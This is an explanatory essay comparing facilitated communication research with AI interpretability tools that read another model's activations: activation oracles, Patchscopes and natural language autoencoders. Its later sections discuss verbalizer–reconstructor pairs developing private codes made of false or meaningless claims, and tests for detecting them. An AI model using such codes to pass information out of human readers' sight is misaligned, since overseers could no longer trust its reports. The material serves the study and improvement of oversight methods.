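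| What the students did or saw | Easy questions right | Credit given to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Touched the partner (third experiment) | 87% | 36% |
| Saw the favourable film | 82% for both film groups together | 41% |
| Saw the debunking film | 82% for both film groups together | 24% |
| Touched the partner (fifth experiment) | 92% | 43% |
| Did not touch the partner | 94% | 32% |

The favourable film led students to give their partner more credit for the answers, but it did not affect accuracy. Students who saw it were also more inclined to agree that the partner's finger had moved, or that a pulse had come from it, just before they pressed a key, even though the partner had no answer to signal. Touch seemed to raise the credit too, although that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

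The students who saw the debunking film still gave the partner 24 per cent. Some of that may only reflect a reluctance to mark the end of a scale, and Wegner and colleagues admit that zero is a strict standard.

In all three experiments, a student's accuracy had almost no relation to how much credit they gave the partner (the correlations were −0.16, −0.01 and −0.16). This is probably because accuracy depends on whether the student knows the answer, while credit depends on whether the partner seems a plausible cause. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because most students got nearly all the easy questions right, so accuracy varied little. The films are better evidence, since they shifted credit by 17 points without changing accuracy.

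Outside the laboratory, the two steps can reinforce each other. Unlike the students, facilitators see the words appear, and a message that seems to succeed strengthens the belief that shapes the next one. "It's a circle," Boynton told The Daily Orange. She believed that Betsy was telling her about abuse, reacted with alarm, and came to feel that she was the only person Betsy trusted. A frightened and protective facilitator comes to expect more frightening things, which can shape later messages.

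People don't always misjudge their part in a shared action, however. In *ERP correlates of agency processing in joint action*, Hughes and Gooding (2025) had participants move a pointer like the one on a Ouija board, supposedly together with an experimenter. Their hands were hidden from view. When the experimenter never touched the pointer, participants rated their own responsibility for the outcome as highly as when they knew they were acting alone. When the experimenter held it lightly at first and let go three seconds before the end, the ratings fell, although the participant alone controlled the final position. In that experiment, a slight physical sign of a partner lowered participants' sense of responsibility, while the mere suggestion of one did not. A facilitator gets such signs all the time, because the client's hand has weight and moves.

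### Small movements and long messages

What facilitators do is usually called the ideomotor response, a small muscle movement that a thought sets off without any intention to move. The physiologist William Carpenter coined the term in 1852. A familiar example is a hand-held pendulum that starts to swing in the direction the holder is thinking about.

*Facilitated Communication as an Ideomotor Response* (Burgess, Kirsch and colleagues, 1998) tested this explanation with 40 college students. The team included Howard Shane, who had tested Betsy and Boynton. The students learned the method from a commercial training video and then facilitated for a confederate described to them as developmentally disabled and unable to speak. All 40 produced responses that they credited at least partly to her, and most credited her entirely. Eighty-nine per cent produced responses that matched information they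 had been given, most of which she didn't know. Students who responded more strongly to a pendulum also tended to produce more of these matching responses. Hearing about the controversy over the method made no difference.

After watching one video, ordinary students acting as facilitators made the same mistake as the professionals. This makes the mistake hard to explain by years of emotional investment or a rare psychological condition.

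Emiko Kezuka (1997) measured the movements themselves, in a study that *What we can learn about FC, the Pseudo-ESP Phenomenon, and Facilitator Cueing* describes. A girl, J, had typed letters, poetry and essays for more than six years while her mother or other helpers touched her. She could press keys alone but had never produced a message alone. Kezuka had J's mother hold one end of a rod attached to J's finger, and a strain gauge recorded the force between them. The mother's force held the finger back when it started to leave the right key and pulled it back when it overshot. Slowed-down video showed J making quick, repeated movements above the keys, apparently waiting for a change in pressure that told her to drop her finger.

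Kezuka then tried similar tasks with people who had no disability. According to *Controlled Studies*, in an experiment with 32 of them, contact produced more correct answers than visual cues alone, and practice helped. Some of those receiving the cues said their hands felt heavy after passing the right answer. Kezuka concluded that unconscious force from the helper, together with the client's learned responses to it, could explain the typing.

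Wegner and colleagues doubt that ideomotor movements can fully explain facilitated communication. Such movements tend to be small and brief. They seldom account for long actions with many stages, and typing a facilitated essay is a very long action.

Kezuka's measurements partly answer the point about size. The client supplies most of the motion, so the facilitator only has to stop it in the right place, then do the same for the next letter. In *Predictive minds in Ouija board sessions*, Andersen, Nielbo and colleagues (2018) suggest how single letters might add up to a message. They fitted eye trackers to 20 pairs of volunteers at a Ouija conference and recorded whether anyone looked at a letter before the pointer reached it. In meaningful answers, the early letters were hard to predict, but the players' chance of looking ahead rose by about 5 per cent with each letter. The first letters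 may be more or less accidental, but as more are added, fewer words fit, until both players can predict the answer.

That is only a partial reply. More than half of the Ouija answers analysed were gibberish, such as "STACW", and the meaningful ones included things like a first name. Nobody produces a grammatical essay this way. The ideomotor response can explain how a choice of letter gets from the facilitator to the client's finger unnoticed, but not where the sentence came from. Wegner and colleagues offer a more convincing explanation for that. They propose that the facilitator composes the sentence with the same abilities that anyone uses to write, and misjudges whose it is. Some of the help is more obvious. Facilitators say that they sometimes guess what a client wants to say and type the first letters to get them started, or finish a word once they have the gist.

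Facilitators are also busy. *How Effectively does the Ideomotor Response Explain Cueing in Facilitated Communication?* lists the tasks that Genae Hall identified in 1993, which include isolating the client's index finger, positioning the arm, pulling the hand back after each letter, steering it away from obvious errors and keeping up a rhythm. Hall thought that facilitators with so much to do might fail to notice or edit their own contribution. The message could then look strange to them, which would seem to confirm that someone else had written it.

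In *Prisoners of Silence*, a mother said she had been openly moving her daughter Stacy's hand to spell "D-A-D", without success. One day, when the father was out, the typing came out as "IMSNOS". The mother read this as "I miss nose", since the father always greeted Stacy by wiggling his nose, and she took it as proof that Stacy was communicating. We can't tell from the story who chose the six letters, but the mother turned them into a sentence.

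### What this means for other interpreters

The effect in Wegner and colleagues' experiments did not depend on disability, and in the fifth experiment it did not depend on touch either. Their results should worry anyone who interprets for a source that can't easily object. An interpreter's sincerity is evidence of what the interpreter believes about the source, and the films showed that this belief can change without affecting the accuracy of the answers. Trying not to influence the answers doesn't guarantee success, because the students who tried hardest to answer randomly only thought they had succeeded. The feeling of receiving a message isn't evidence either, since students reported a pulse from the fingers of someone who had nothing to convey.

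Surprise may be just as unreliable. Discover's *What's The Spooky Science Behind The Ouija Board?* describes a 2012 experiment in which a blindfolded participant's partner secretly let go of the pointer. Participants did better with the board than without it on questions they were unsure about. A later version with a pendulum found no such advantage, so the effect may not be real. If it is, an interpreter can be surprised by a correct answer that came from their own memory.

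The partner who has no information is the cleanest negative control in this literature, because any correct answer must come from somewhere else. When a real client fails a test, people can argue about what the client remembered or could spell, but that argument isn't available when the partner's headphones carried no questions. The design also sets the score that a real source has to beat. On easy questions that score is 87 per cent, which students reached with no help, rather than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On hard questions students scored only 51 to 60 per cent across the three experiments, so those questions leave far more room for a real partner's knowledge to show.

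This control measures what interpreters can produce by themselves, but only a message-passing test can show whether they would ignore a partner who did have something to say.

A language model can answer from its own knowledge without any feeling, including a feeling of authorship, so a verbalizer can do this without being sincere, deceived or dishonest. The people using the verbalizer can then be the ones who credit its answer to the target model. An analyst asks what the target model is thinking, the verbalizer words its answer as a report on that model, and a reader takes it as one.

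The muscular half of the explanation does not apply to verbalizers. An activation also differs from the silent partner, because it usually carries information that a verbalizer may well use. Researchers can measure what a verbalizer can write without that information by withholding the activation or replacing it with noise. Telling the verbalizer to report only what is in the activation would be a poor substitute, because Wegner and colleagues' students answered the questions themselves despite clear instructions not to.

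## How language models are trained to describe another model's activations

How researchers build a verbalizer affects what it can add to a readout. Most verbalizers start as a copy of the target model, because a copy already computes the same kind of activations and needs less training to use them. The copy also starts with everything the target model learned in training. If a readout mentions that Everest is in Nepal, that fact may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer itself.

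### Methods that need no training

The simplest approach relies on the fact that a language model can repeat or describe something in its prompt. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, put an activation where a word would normally go:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activation at one layer for one token.
2. Write a second prompt with a placeholder in it, such as "lamp → lamp; river → river; ?", which invites the model to repeat whatever stands at the question mark.
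3. Run the model on the second prompt, up to a chosen layer.
4. Overwrite the placeholder's list of numbers with the saved activation, and let the run continue until it produces words.

Researchers can also prompt for a description instead of a repetition. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used such a prompt on activations from the last token of "Alexander the Great", taken from one layer after another. The readouts changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and finally to Alexander. The prompt stayed the same, so its wording can't explain the change.

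The model's pretrained knowledge can enter after step 4. With the prompt "The capital of X is", an activation that identifies only France is enough to produce "Paris", because the remaining layers can supply the capital. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a successful readout doesn't prove that the activation held all the information in the readout. The second run never includes the original text, so information from that text can reach it only through the activation.

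Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, used nearly the same procedure and ran into the problem from another side. Their model tended to keep writing after it had said what the activation contained. Given the readout "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", they wanted to know whether the activation held the whole statement or only the mountain. They therefore gave each word a relevancy score:

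relevancy = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 after "Mount" with the activation in place and 0.05 without it. Its score would be 0.85. Suppose "attraction" has a probability of 0.62 with the activation and 0.60 without it, because the preceding words "popular tourist" already make it likely. Its score would be 0.02.

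The relevancy score is a negative control for each word. It detects text that merely continues the sentence, but not the Paris problem. "Paris" would score highly even if the activation held nothing about capitals, because the model gets the prompt's country only from the activation.

### Fine-tuning on questions and answers

A language model doesn't normally receive a late-layer activation in place of a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, presents fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on examples of one task, as the remedy for that mismatch. Each example needs an activation, a question about it and a correct answer, but nobody has a ready supply of correct answers about activations.

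Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, got around the shortage by deciding in advance what the target model would be doing. They had OpenAI's o1-preview write instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, along with 16,732 pairs of questions and answers about how a model with those instructions would behave. They then gave the target model an instruction and a conversation, and took its activations from layer 15. They inserted these at the bottom of the decoder, a second copy of the model, and adjusted the decoder's weights to make the prepared answers more probable.

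A decoder that received the activations for the instruction might learn only to copy it. So in examples built on the conversation, Pan and colleagues masked those activations, and the decoder had to find traces of the pirate in the activations for later tokens.

The training answers are a new way for outside information to enter the decoder's descriptions. Their author had read the instruction but had never seen an activation, and nobody checked whether each answer could be recovered from its activations. Suppose the activations show only that the assistant is talking like a sailor, but the prepared answer says it is a pirate with a parrot. Training then rewards the decoder for mentioning the parrot. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) criticize the LatentQA data for this problem. They think many of its answers are hard to retrieve from the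 activations, which may teach a decoder to guess.

### A million examples for an activation oracle

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) wanted a decoder that could answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those it was trained on. They kept some of the LatentQA data and added two much larger tasks, for a total of about a million training examples.

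| Training task | Examples | What the oracle has to answer | Where the correct answer comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting nearby words | 600,000 | Which words came just before or after this? | The text itself |
| Classification | 336,000 | Is this sentiment positive? Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Questions about instructions | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A language model that had read the instructions |

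The prompt to the oracle gives the number of the layer, then one placeholder for each activation, then the question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds the activation *a* to the list of numbers *p* that the oracle has computed at the placeholder:

p′ = p + ‖p‖ · a / ‖a‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. Dividing by ‖a‖ and multiplying by ‖p‖ gives every activation the same length as the list it is added to. If *p* has length 10 and *a* has length 40, the program shrinks *a* to a quarter of its size before adding it. The oracle therefore gets the activation's direction but not its original length, and can't report anything that the target model stores in the length alone. Karvonen and colleagues chose addition because overwriting the placeholder, as Pan and colleagues did, made the numbers there grow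 enormously during training.

Training changes only a small set of added weights and leaves the copied ones unchanged. This took roughly ten hours on one high-end processor for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion weights.

The last column of the table matters most for authorship. All the correct answers come from the text, from someone's labels for the text, or from a model that was given the text. The word-prediction task directly trains the oracle to recover text from activations. Researchers then ask the oracle what the target model believes or intends, and hope that the skill carries over. The skill partly carries over, since oracles can sometimes name a secret that the target model learned in fine-tuning and that appears nowhere in its input.

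Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, gives an example of how the hope could fail. A target model may represent several facts about a user without ever inferring that the user is Irish. An oracle trained to guess nationalities might infer this from those facts itself and answer "Irish".

Karvonen and colleagues also didn't train their oracles to express uncertainty, so an oracle will often give a definite answer even when its confidence is low.

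### The round trip of a natural language autoencoder

Oracles depend on answers that people or other models prepared. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, dispensed with most of them by using the activation as its own answer key. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, joins two models:

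- The verbalizer is a copy of the target model. It gets a fixed prompt asking for a description of an activation, with the activation in place of one word. It then writes four or five short passages.
- The reconstructor is another copy, cut off at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a list of numbers that should match the original activation.

Training tries to make the two lists match. If *a* is an activation, *z* a description that the verbalizer writes for it and *R(z)* the reconstructor's output, the loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

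L = average of ‖a − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report success as the fraction of variance explained, where *ā* is the average activation:

variance explained = 1 − L / (average of ‖a − ā‖²)

A reconstructor that ignored the descriptions could do no better than output the average every time, which would score 0. A perfect reconstructor would score 1.

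A small example has four activations, each made of two numbers. They point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) and down (0, −1). Their average is (0, 0), and the squared distance from each activation to that average is 1, so the bottom of the fraction is 1.

Suppose the reconstructor reads the description of the right-pointing activation and outputs (0.96, 0.28). The squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08. Suppose the squared error is also 0.08 for left and up, but the reconstructor outputs (0.8, −0.6) for down, giving an error of 0.8² + 0.4² = 0.80. The average loss is (0.08 + 0.08 + 0.08 + 0.80) / 4 = 0.26, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.26 / 1 = 0.74.

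A score of 0.74 is good by the standards of real natural language autoencoders, yet the reconstruction of "down" points more to the right than down. The calculation does not test whether the descriptions are true, so 0.74 does not mean that 74 per cent of their statements are true.

### The warm start and the two training steps

An untrained copy of the target model writes nonsense when it gets an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues began with a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5, another Anthropic model, summarize each one. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

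The prompt asked Opus 4.5 for the four or five features a language model would most need in order to predict what came next, and told it to concentrate on what the model must be "thinking about". One passage on Korean history broke off mid-title, at "Annals of the Jos". Opus 4.5 wrote in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty must be completed first. That is a sensible guess about what the target model represents, but Opus 4.5 made it from the text, without seeing the activation.

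After the warm start, which trains the pair on summaries of the text alone, the variance explained is already about 0.3 to 0.4, roughly halfway to the final score.

The main training needs no summaries. At each step, the verbalizer writes descriptions for a batch of activations, and the two models learn from these descriptions in different ways.

The reconstructor learns by supervised regression. Each description is paired with the original activation as the correct answer, and training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the squared error.

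The verbalizer learns by reinforcement instead, because its output is a sequence of separate words, and "king" can't be changed gradually into "queen". It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each gets a reward of −‖a − R(z)‖², which is higher when the reconstruction is closer to the activation. If three descriptions leave errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.4, so training makes descriptions like the first two more likely and ones like the third less likely.

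*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's probabilities for each word move away from those it had after the warm start. The penalty helps keep the descriptions readable, but it also keeps them close to the habits of the summaries, whatever those habits are.

The summaries consist of short paragraphs with bold headings, and the finished verbalizer still writes that way. Habits of content are harder to spot than this formatting. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and inevitably introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully. If Opus 4.5 tends to describe a text in terms of genre and expected next words, the verbalizer will tend to describe activations in those terms too, whether or not they suit what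 the target model is doing.

The finished autoencoders explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance. This fraction rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so progress slows as training goes on. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, raising it from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

### What good reconstruction guarantees

Reconstruction is somewhat like a message-passing test, because only the verbalizer receives the activation and the reconstructor receives only the description. If the reconstruction is closer to the original activation than the average activation is, the description must contain information about the original. A score of 0.6 to 0.8 therefore shows that the descriptions, taken together, depend on the activations.

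In Howard Shane's test of Betsy Wheaton, though, an outsider could compare the typed word with the picture. The reconstructor is trained on this one verbalizer's descriptions and adapts to whatever they turn out to mean. A scorer who worked the same way would learn from experience that "ball" meant Betsy had seen a key, and would mark "ball" as correct.

In the example with four activations, the verbalizer could write "cheese" for right, "Tuesday" for left, "violin" for up and "fog" for down. Once the reconstructor had learned this private code, it could recover each activation exactly, and the variance explained would be 1. A human reader would learn nothing about the activations from these words, or would be misled by them.

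A description that copied the input text would also score well, because the reconstructor consists of the target model's own early layers, which could come close to recomputing the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliante and colleagues find that descriptions sometimes quote the text word for word. Descriptions have fewer than 500 tokens, so they can't copy the longest training texts in full.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, distinguish identifying an activation from describing it. "The man with the red umbrella" can pick out the right person in a crowd even if his umbrella is orange. Likewise, a false description can contain enough information to single out the right activation, which is all the loss requires.

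Zhang and Turner (2026) found experimental support for this in *How robust are natural language autoencoders to initialization?* by changing the summaries used in the warm start. They used the warm start to train one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to produce implausible statements. After the full training, 99.3 per cent of its statements were still implausible, but it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as autoencoders with a normal start. Even with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21 per cent to 7.6 per cent during training.

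So two verbalizers can get almost the same score while making very different claims, and the warm start largely determines which claims a reader sees. Zhang and Turner tested one small model, and they say their doubts about the method depend on whether the result holds for larger ones. But the loss gives no particular reason to expect a different result in larger models.

Training for reconstruction somewhat favors true claims. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions, losing a true claim harmed the reconstruction more on average than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. It also hasn't been enough to make descriptions more truthful over training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat, and in Lek and colleagues' reruns on three open models, unsupported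 claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

### Tests for a private code

The worry about a private code has some experimental support. In early experiments without the warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalizers produce increasingly garbled text while the variance explained kept rising, which means the descriptions were passing more information between the pair of models even as they became unreadable.

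To test whether the trained autoencoders used a subtler code, the researchers altered the descriptions before giving them to the reconstructor. Paraphrasing removes signals that depend on word choice, shuffling the passages removes signals that depend on their order, and translating into French changes nearly every word. If the reconstructor relied on any such signal, the variance explained should fall sharply even though the meaning is unchanged.

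The score fell only a little in all three tests, and the gap did not widen during training. Two harsher changes, removing contradictory claims from the descriptions and cutting the descriptions to two or three sentences, lowered the score more. Both remove information as well as wording, so scores should fall whether or not the descriptions contain a code.

Experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the meaning of descriptions also count against a code. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse and the carrots to cheese in the description, then ran both versions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two outputs to Opus 4.6's activation. When this change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with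 "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the completions were odd.

That result might only show that adding "mouse" to an activation makes a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt offered a reward for even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the activation. Odd answers became more common, and a random change to the activation had less effect. At least for words like these, the reconstructor seems to use their ordinary meaning.

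Paraphrase and translation can't detect every private code, because they preserve claims, including false ones. Suppose a pair of models uses "the text mentions a king" to signal formal prose. A French translation still mentions a king, so the reconstructor still receives the signal.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) looked for codes made out of false claims. He trained small autoencoders on stories and marketplace scenes made by filling in a fixed template, so he knew exactly what each text had said by the point where he took the activation. He then changed one claim at a time in the descriptions. If changing a claim made the reconstruction worse, the reconstructor had been relying on that claim, and he could check whether it was true.

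In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor relied on false claims. One of these claims, in a marketplace scene, concerned a blank that the target model had not yet reached, so the activation could not have contained that information. The verbalizer's sentence carried information about something else.

Dingeto confirmed this with a check missing from the autoencoder's training, replacing the original reconstructor with an independent one that had never trained on that verbalizer's descriptions. With the original reconstructor, between 53 and 89 per cent of changes to the coded claims mattered. With the independent one, 8 to 23 per cent did, while true claims remained important. The independent reconstructor could therefore interpret the descriptions well enough, but it had not learned the code.

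These were toy systems, and it isn't known how often large autoencoders do the same. Dingeto also examined the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B and found a different weakness. Its reconstructions survived paraphrase but collapsed when he masked the content words, as one would expect if ordinary meaning carried the information. Yet only about 2 per cent of specific claims made a detectable difference when he changed them. The reconstructions depended almost entirely on the general subject of the text, and names, numbers and other details contributed little.

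The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because the test is not very sensitive. When Dingeto knew that a topic was in the activation, the test detected it only 28 per cent of the time. Still, a readout sounds as if it came from one particular activation because of its details.

### Changes to the recipes in 2026

Several newer training methods try to block one of these routes for outside information. Bauer and colleagues, who had criticised the LatentQA answers, instead used questions about the target model's own written reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each piece of reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the words of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's activations on it.

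This change alone raised the oracle's score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. Using activations from five neighbouring layers, adding more text written by the target model and inserting the activations more strongly raised it to 0.435. But a language model still judged what the activations might plausibly contain.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle that receives activations from every layer of the target model, each inserted at the matching layer of the oracle. Three-eighths of the training examples are about the user, and another three-eighths train the oracle to predict nearby text. In the remaining quarter, it predicts the target model's responses or next reasoning step. Using every layer gives the oracle more of what the target model computed, but it also includes the earliest layers, where activations are still close to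 the input words, which may make it easier for the oracle to copy the text.

Lek and colleagues changed the autoencoder's reward. In the example with four activations, suppose the description is only "horizontal", which correctly rules out up and down. The average of left and right is (0, 0), the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than it would be without the description, and the description gets no reward for being correct.

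Their method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation as well as the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise. If the noisy version could be either "right" or "up", the description "horizontal" is rewarded because it tells the reconstructor which one is correct. On three open models, descriptions stayed about as informative as with the older reward, and unsupported claims increased less or not at all. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that Flow-NLA still doesn't reward truth directly.

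Dingeto's remedy is to train the target model instead of the verbalizer. Simple classifiers added during training have to read chosen facts from the target model's activations, which pushes the model to store those facts in an easily readable form. In the artificial stories and scenes, new verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. With Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, the verbalizer stated them correctly only 44 to 46 per cent of the time, although a separate classifier could read them reliably. The method works only for facts chosen in advance, and only if the person who wants the readout can retrain the target model.

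## Readouts that repeat the prompt or follow the question

A verbalizer that recovers the parcel complaint from the target model's activations can pick out the two delivery dates itself and attribute the resulting suspicion to the target model. This is text inversion, which means recovering the text that produced an activation and answering from that text. Activation oracles are trained mostly to predict nearby words, which gives them plenty of practice at recovering text. Analysts usually have the text already, so they need a way to tell whether a readout contains anything more.

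### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Swapping in an activation from another complaint doesn't detect text inversion. If the second complaint has only one date, the suspicion will probably disappear from the readout whether the target model had been suspicious of the first customer or the verbalizer had merely recovered the two dates, because the readout depends on the activation in both cases.

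For a given target model, the activation is a function of the input. Write *θ* for the model's weights, *v* for the words at the position where a researcher takes the activation, and *u* for everything earlier in the input. Then

a = f(u, v; θ)

and if *u*, *v* and *θ* all stay the same, so does *a*. Anyone with the full text and a copy of the model can compute the activation, so it can't contain anything that the text and the model don't jointly determine. To tell the model's state apart from the words, a researcher has to hold the recoverable words fixed and change either the weights or the earlier context.

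Karvonen and colleagues tested oracles on 20 versions of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without stating it. The prompts never mentioned the word, so even a perfect reconstruction of the prompt would not have revealed it.

A researcher can instead change the context by giving the target model two different beginnings followed by the same words, and giving the verbalizer only the activations for those shared words. A verbalizer that relies only on the shared words will give the same answer both times. If the answers differ, it must have used something else in the activations. It may still have used text from the beginnings, though, because the activations for the shared words also carry traces of what came before them.

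### Answering from the text alone

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, checked whether the questions in earlier evaluations of verbalizers required activations. In these evaluations, the target model might read a fragment of text about the iPhone 4s, and the verbalizer would have to name the company that makes the product. Li and colleagues compared Patchscopes and a decoder trained on the LatentQA data with an ordinary copy of the model, which received the fragment and the same question but no activations.

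With Llama 3, the LatentQA decoder and the text-only model both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral, another small model, the text-only model scored highest at 0.68, compared with 0.61 for LatentQA and 0.27 for Patchscopes.

Li and colleagues then measured how much of the text they could recover from the activations. They trained a copy of Llama 3 to reconstruct passages from activations at layer 15. When it had the activations for every token, its reconstructions were almost word-perfect, scoring 95 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how many short runs of words two texts share. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text.

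| Question | LatentQA decoder with activations | Ordinary model with the text | Ordinary model with reconstructed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's currency | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| The country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| An athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| An athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| The company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| A star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
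| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The LatentQA decoder may work by reconstructing the text, or the target model's activations may also represent the currency and the decoder may read it from there. Equal averages can't show which it does, because both methods lead to the same score on this benchmark. The decoder did better on the two questions about athletes, but Li and colleagues counted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, which penalised the ordinary model for its wordier replies.

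A single activation reveals much less, and the best reconstructions from one scored only 13 on the same measure. One turned "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" into "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", and another replaced the brothers Percy and Eric Snow with Michael and Joe Swan. Even so, an ordinary model working from such reconstructions answered 44 per cent of the currency questions correctly.

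These reconstructions keep the text's general subject but lose the particulars. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that natural language autoencoders' descriptions were right about themes more often than about names and quotations. Partial text inversion would produce this pattern, but the pattern doesn't show that autoencoders work that way. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five tests they used to track how informative the descriptions were. They used the tests only to compare autoencoders with one another.

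Karvonen and colleagues gave the oracle only one activation in two-thirds of their classification training examples, because it could solve many of the tasks by text inversion if it got the whole sequence. This makes inversion harder, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that one activation can still reveal the gist of the text.

### The missing dimensions of a swimming pool

In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) report the closest match to a mismatched trial. They wrote 25 pairs of problems for Qwen3-32B, an open model. Each pair had one complete problem and one that lacked a key fact. A complete problem might give a pool's length and width as 25 and 10 metres, while its partner gave only the floor area of 250 square metres. The model's written reasoning was visibly confused on the incomplete problems.

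Jakkli and colleagues picked 54 segments from the reasoning, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in either version and didn't indicate whether anything was missing. They gave the oracle the activations for these segments and asked whether the model was missing information. In another condition, the target model worked on the incomplete problem, but at the chosen point they inserted the exact words from its reasoning on the complete problem.

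| Problem the target model had read | Source of the words whose activations the oracle got | Answers that information was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Reasoning on the complete problem | 59% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning on the incomplete problem | 78% |
| Incomplete | Reasoning on the complete problem | 57% |

In the spliced condition, where the words came from the complete problem but the target model still lacked the dimensions, the rate fell from 78 to 57 per cent. In 53 of the 54 cases, the oracle gave the same yes-or-no answer as it had for the complete problem. Without this condition, the earlier rise from 59 to 78 per cent would look like a modest ability to detect the model's confusion.

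In the picture trials with Betsy Wheaton, each possible author had different information, and the typed word matched Boynton's. Here, the words and the target model's situation suggested different answers, and the oracle's answers matched the words. Every claim that a complete problem lacked information was made up. According to the main text of the write-up, the oracle never identified what was missing from the incomplete problems, though the summary counts one success in 54.

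These answers followed the words, but the experiment lacks a positive control. Jakkli and colleagues don't report a separate check, for instance with a trained classifier, that the activations for those neutral words held any trace of the missing dimensions. If they held none, no decoder could have passed. If they did hold a trace, the oracle might have been unable to put it into words, a possibility that *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) treats as a separate question from whether a concept is in the activation. Counting yes-or-no answers could also hide smaller shifts in the oracle's probabilities.

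### Editing the reasoning upstream

Jakkli and colleagues also studied backtracking, where a model that is reasoning in writing stops, writes something like "Wait", and changes course. They took cases in which the oracle had correctly identified why the model backtracked. Then they edited the earlier reasoning so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, but didn't change the words whose activations the oracle received.

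In one case, the target model was checking that 17 × 23 = 391. In the original version it used an algebraic identity, and the oracle's answer mentioned algebraic identities. In the edited version it checked only the last digit, and the oracle's answer was about uncertainty "beyond the last digit". Both times, the oracle got the activations for the words ". Wait,".

The edited reasoning mentioned the "units digit" just before those words, so this may not be the success it looks like. The oracle's answer changed correctly in eight of the 15 edited cases, and all eight new answers restated a keyword from just before the probed words. In five cases the answer didn't change, and in the other two it changed to something wrong.

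These eight readouts pass the authorship test. The question and the probed words were the same in both versions, so the new content must have come from the activations. But that content was a word an analyst could have read in the line above, so a readout can come from the activations and still contain no privileged information.

### Questions that supply part of the answer

The oracle reported missing information in 59 per cent of the complete problems, perhaps partly because the question "Is the model missing any information?" prompts it to name some. In another test, the target model was working out how many ice cubes were left in a frying pan. When Jakkli and colleagues asked the oracle what information was missing, it named the number of fish caught on the first day. When they asked about alternatives, it named the number of eggs laid by two hens. Both answers fit the form of the questions,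 but their details belonged to some other puzzle. When they asked what number the model was about to produce, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, whether the true answer was −8369 or 138.

In the swimming-pool experiment, the oracle was about 1.3 times as likely (0.78 / 0.59) to answer "yes" when something was missing as when nothing was. If an analyst had thought a missing fact was as likely as not, a "yes" would raise the probability from 50 to about 57 per cent. With the words held constant, the ratio was 0.57 / 0.59, slightly below 1, so a "yes" was no evidence that anything was missing.

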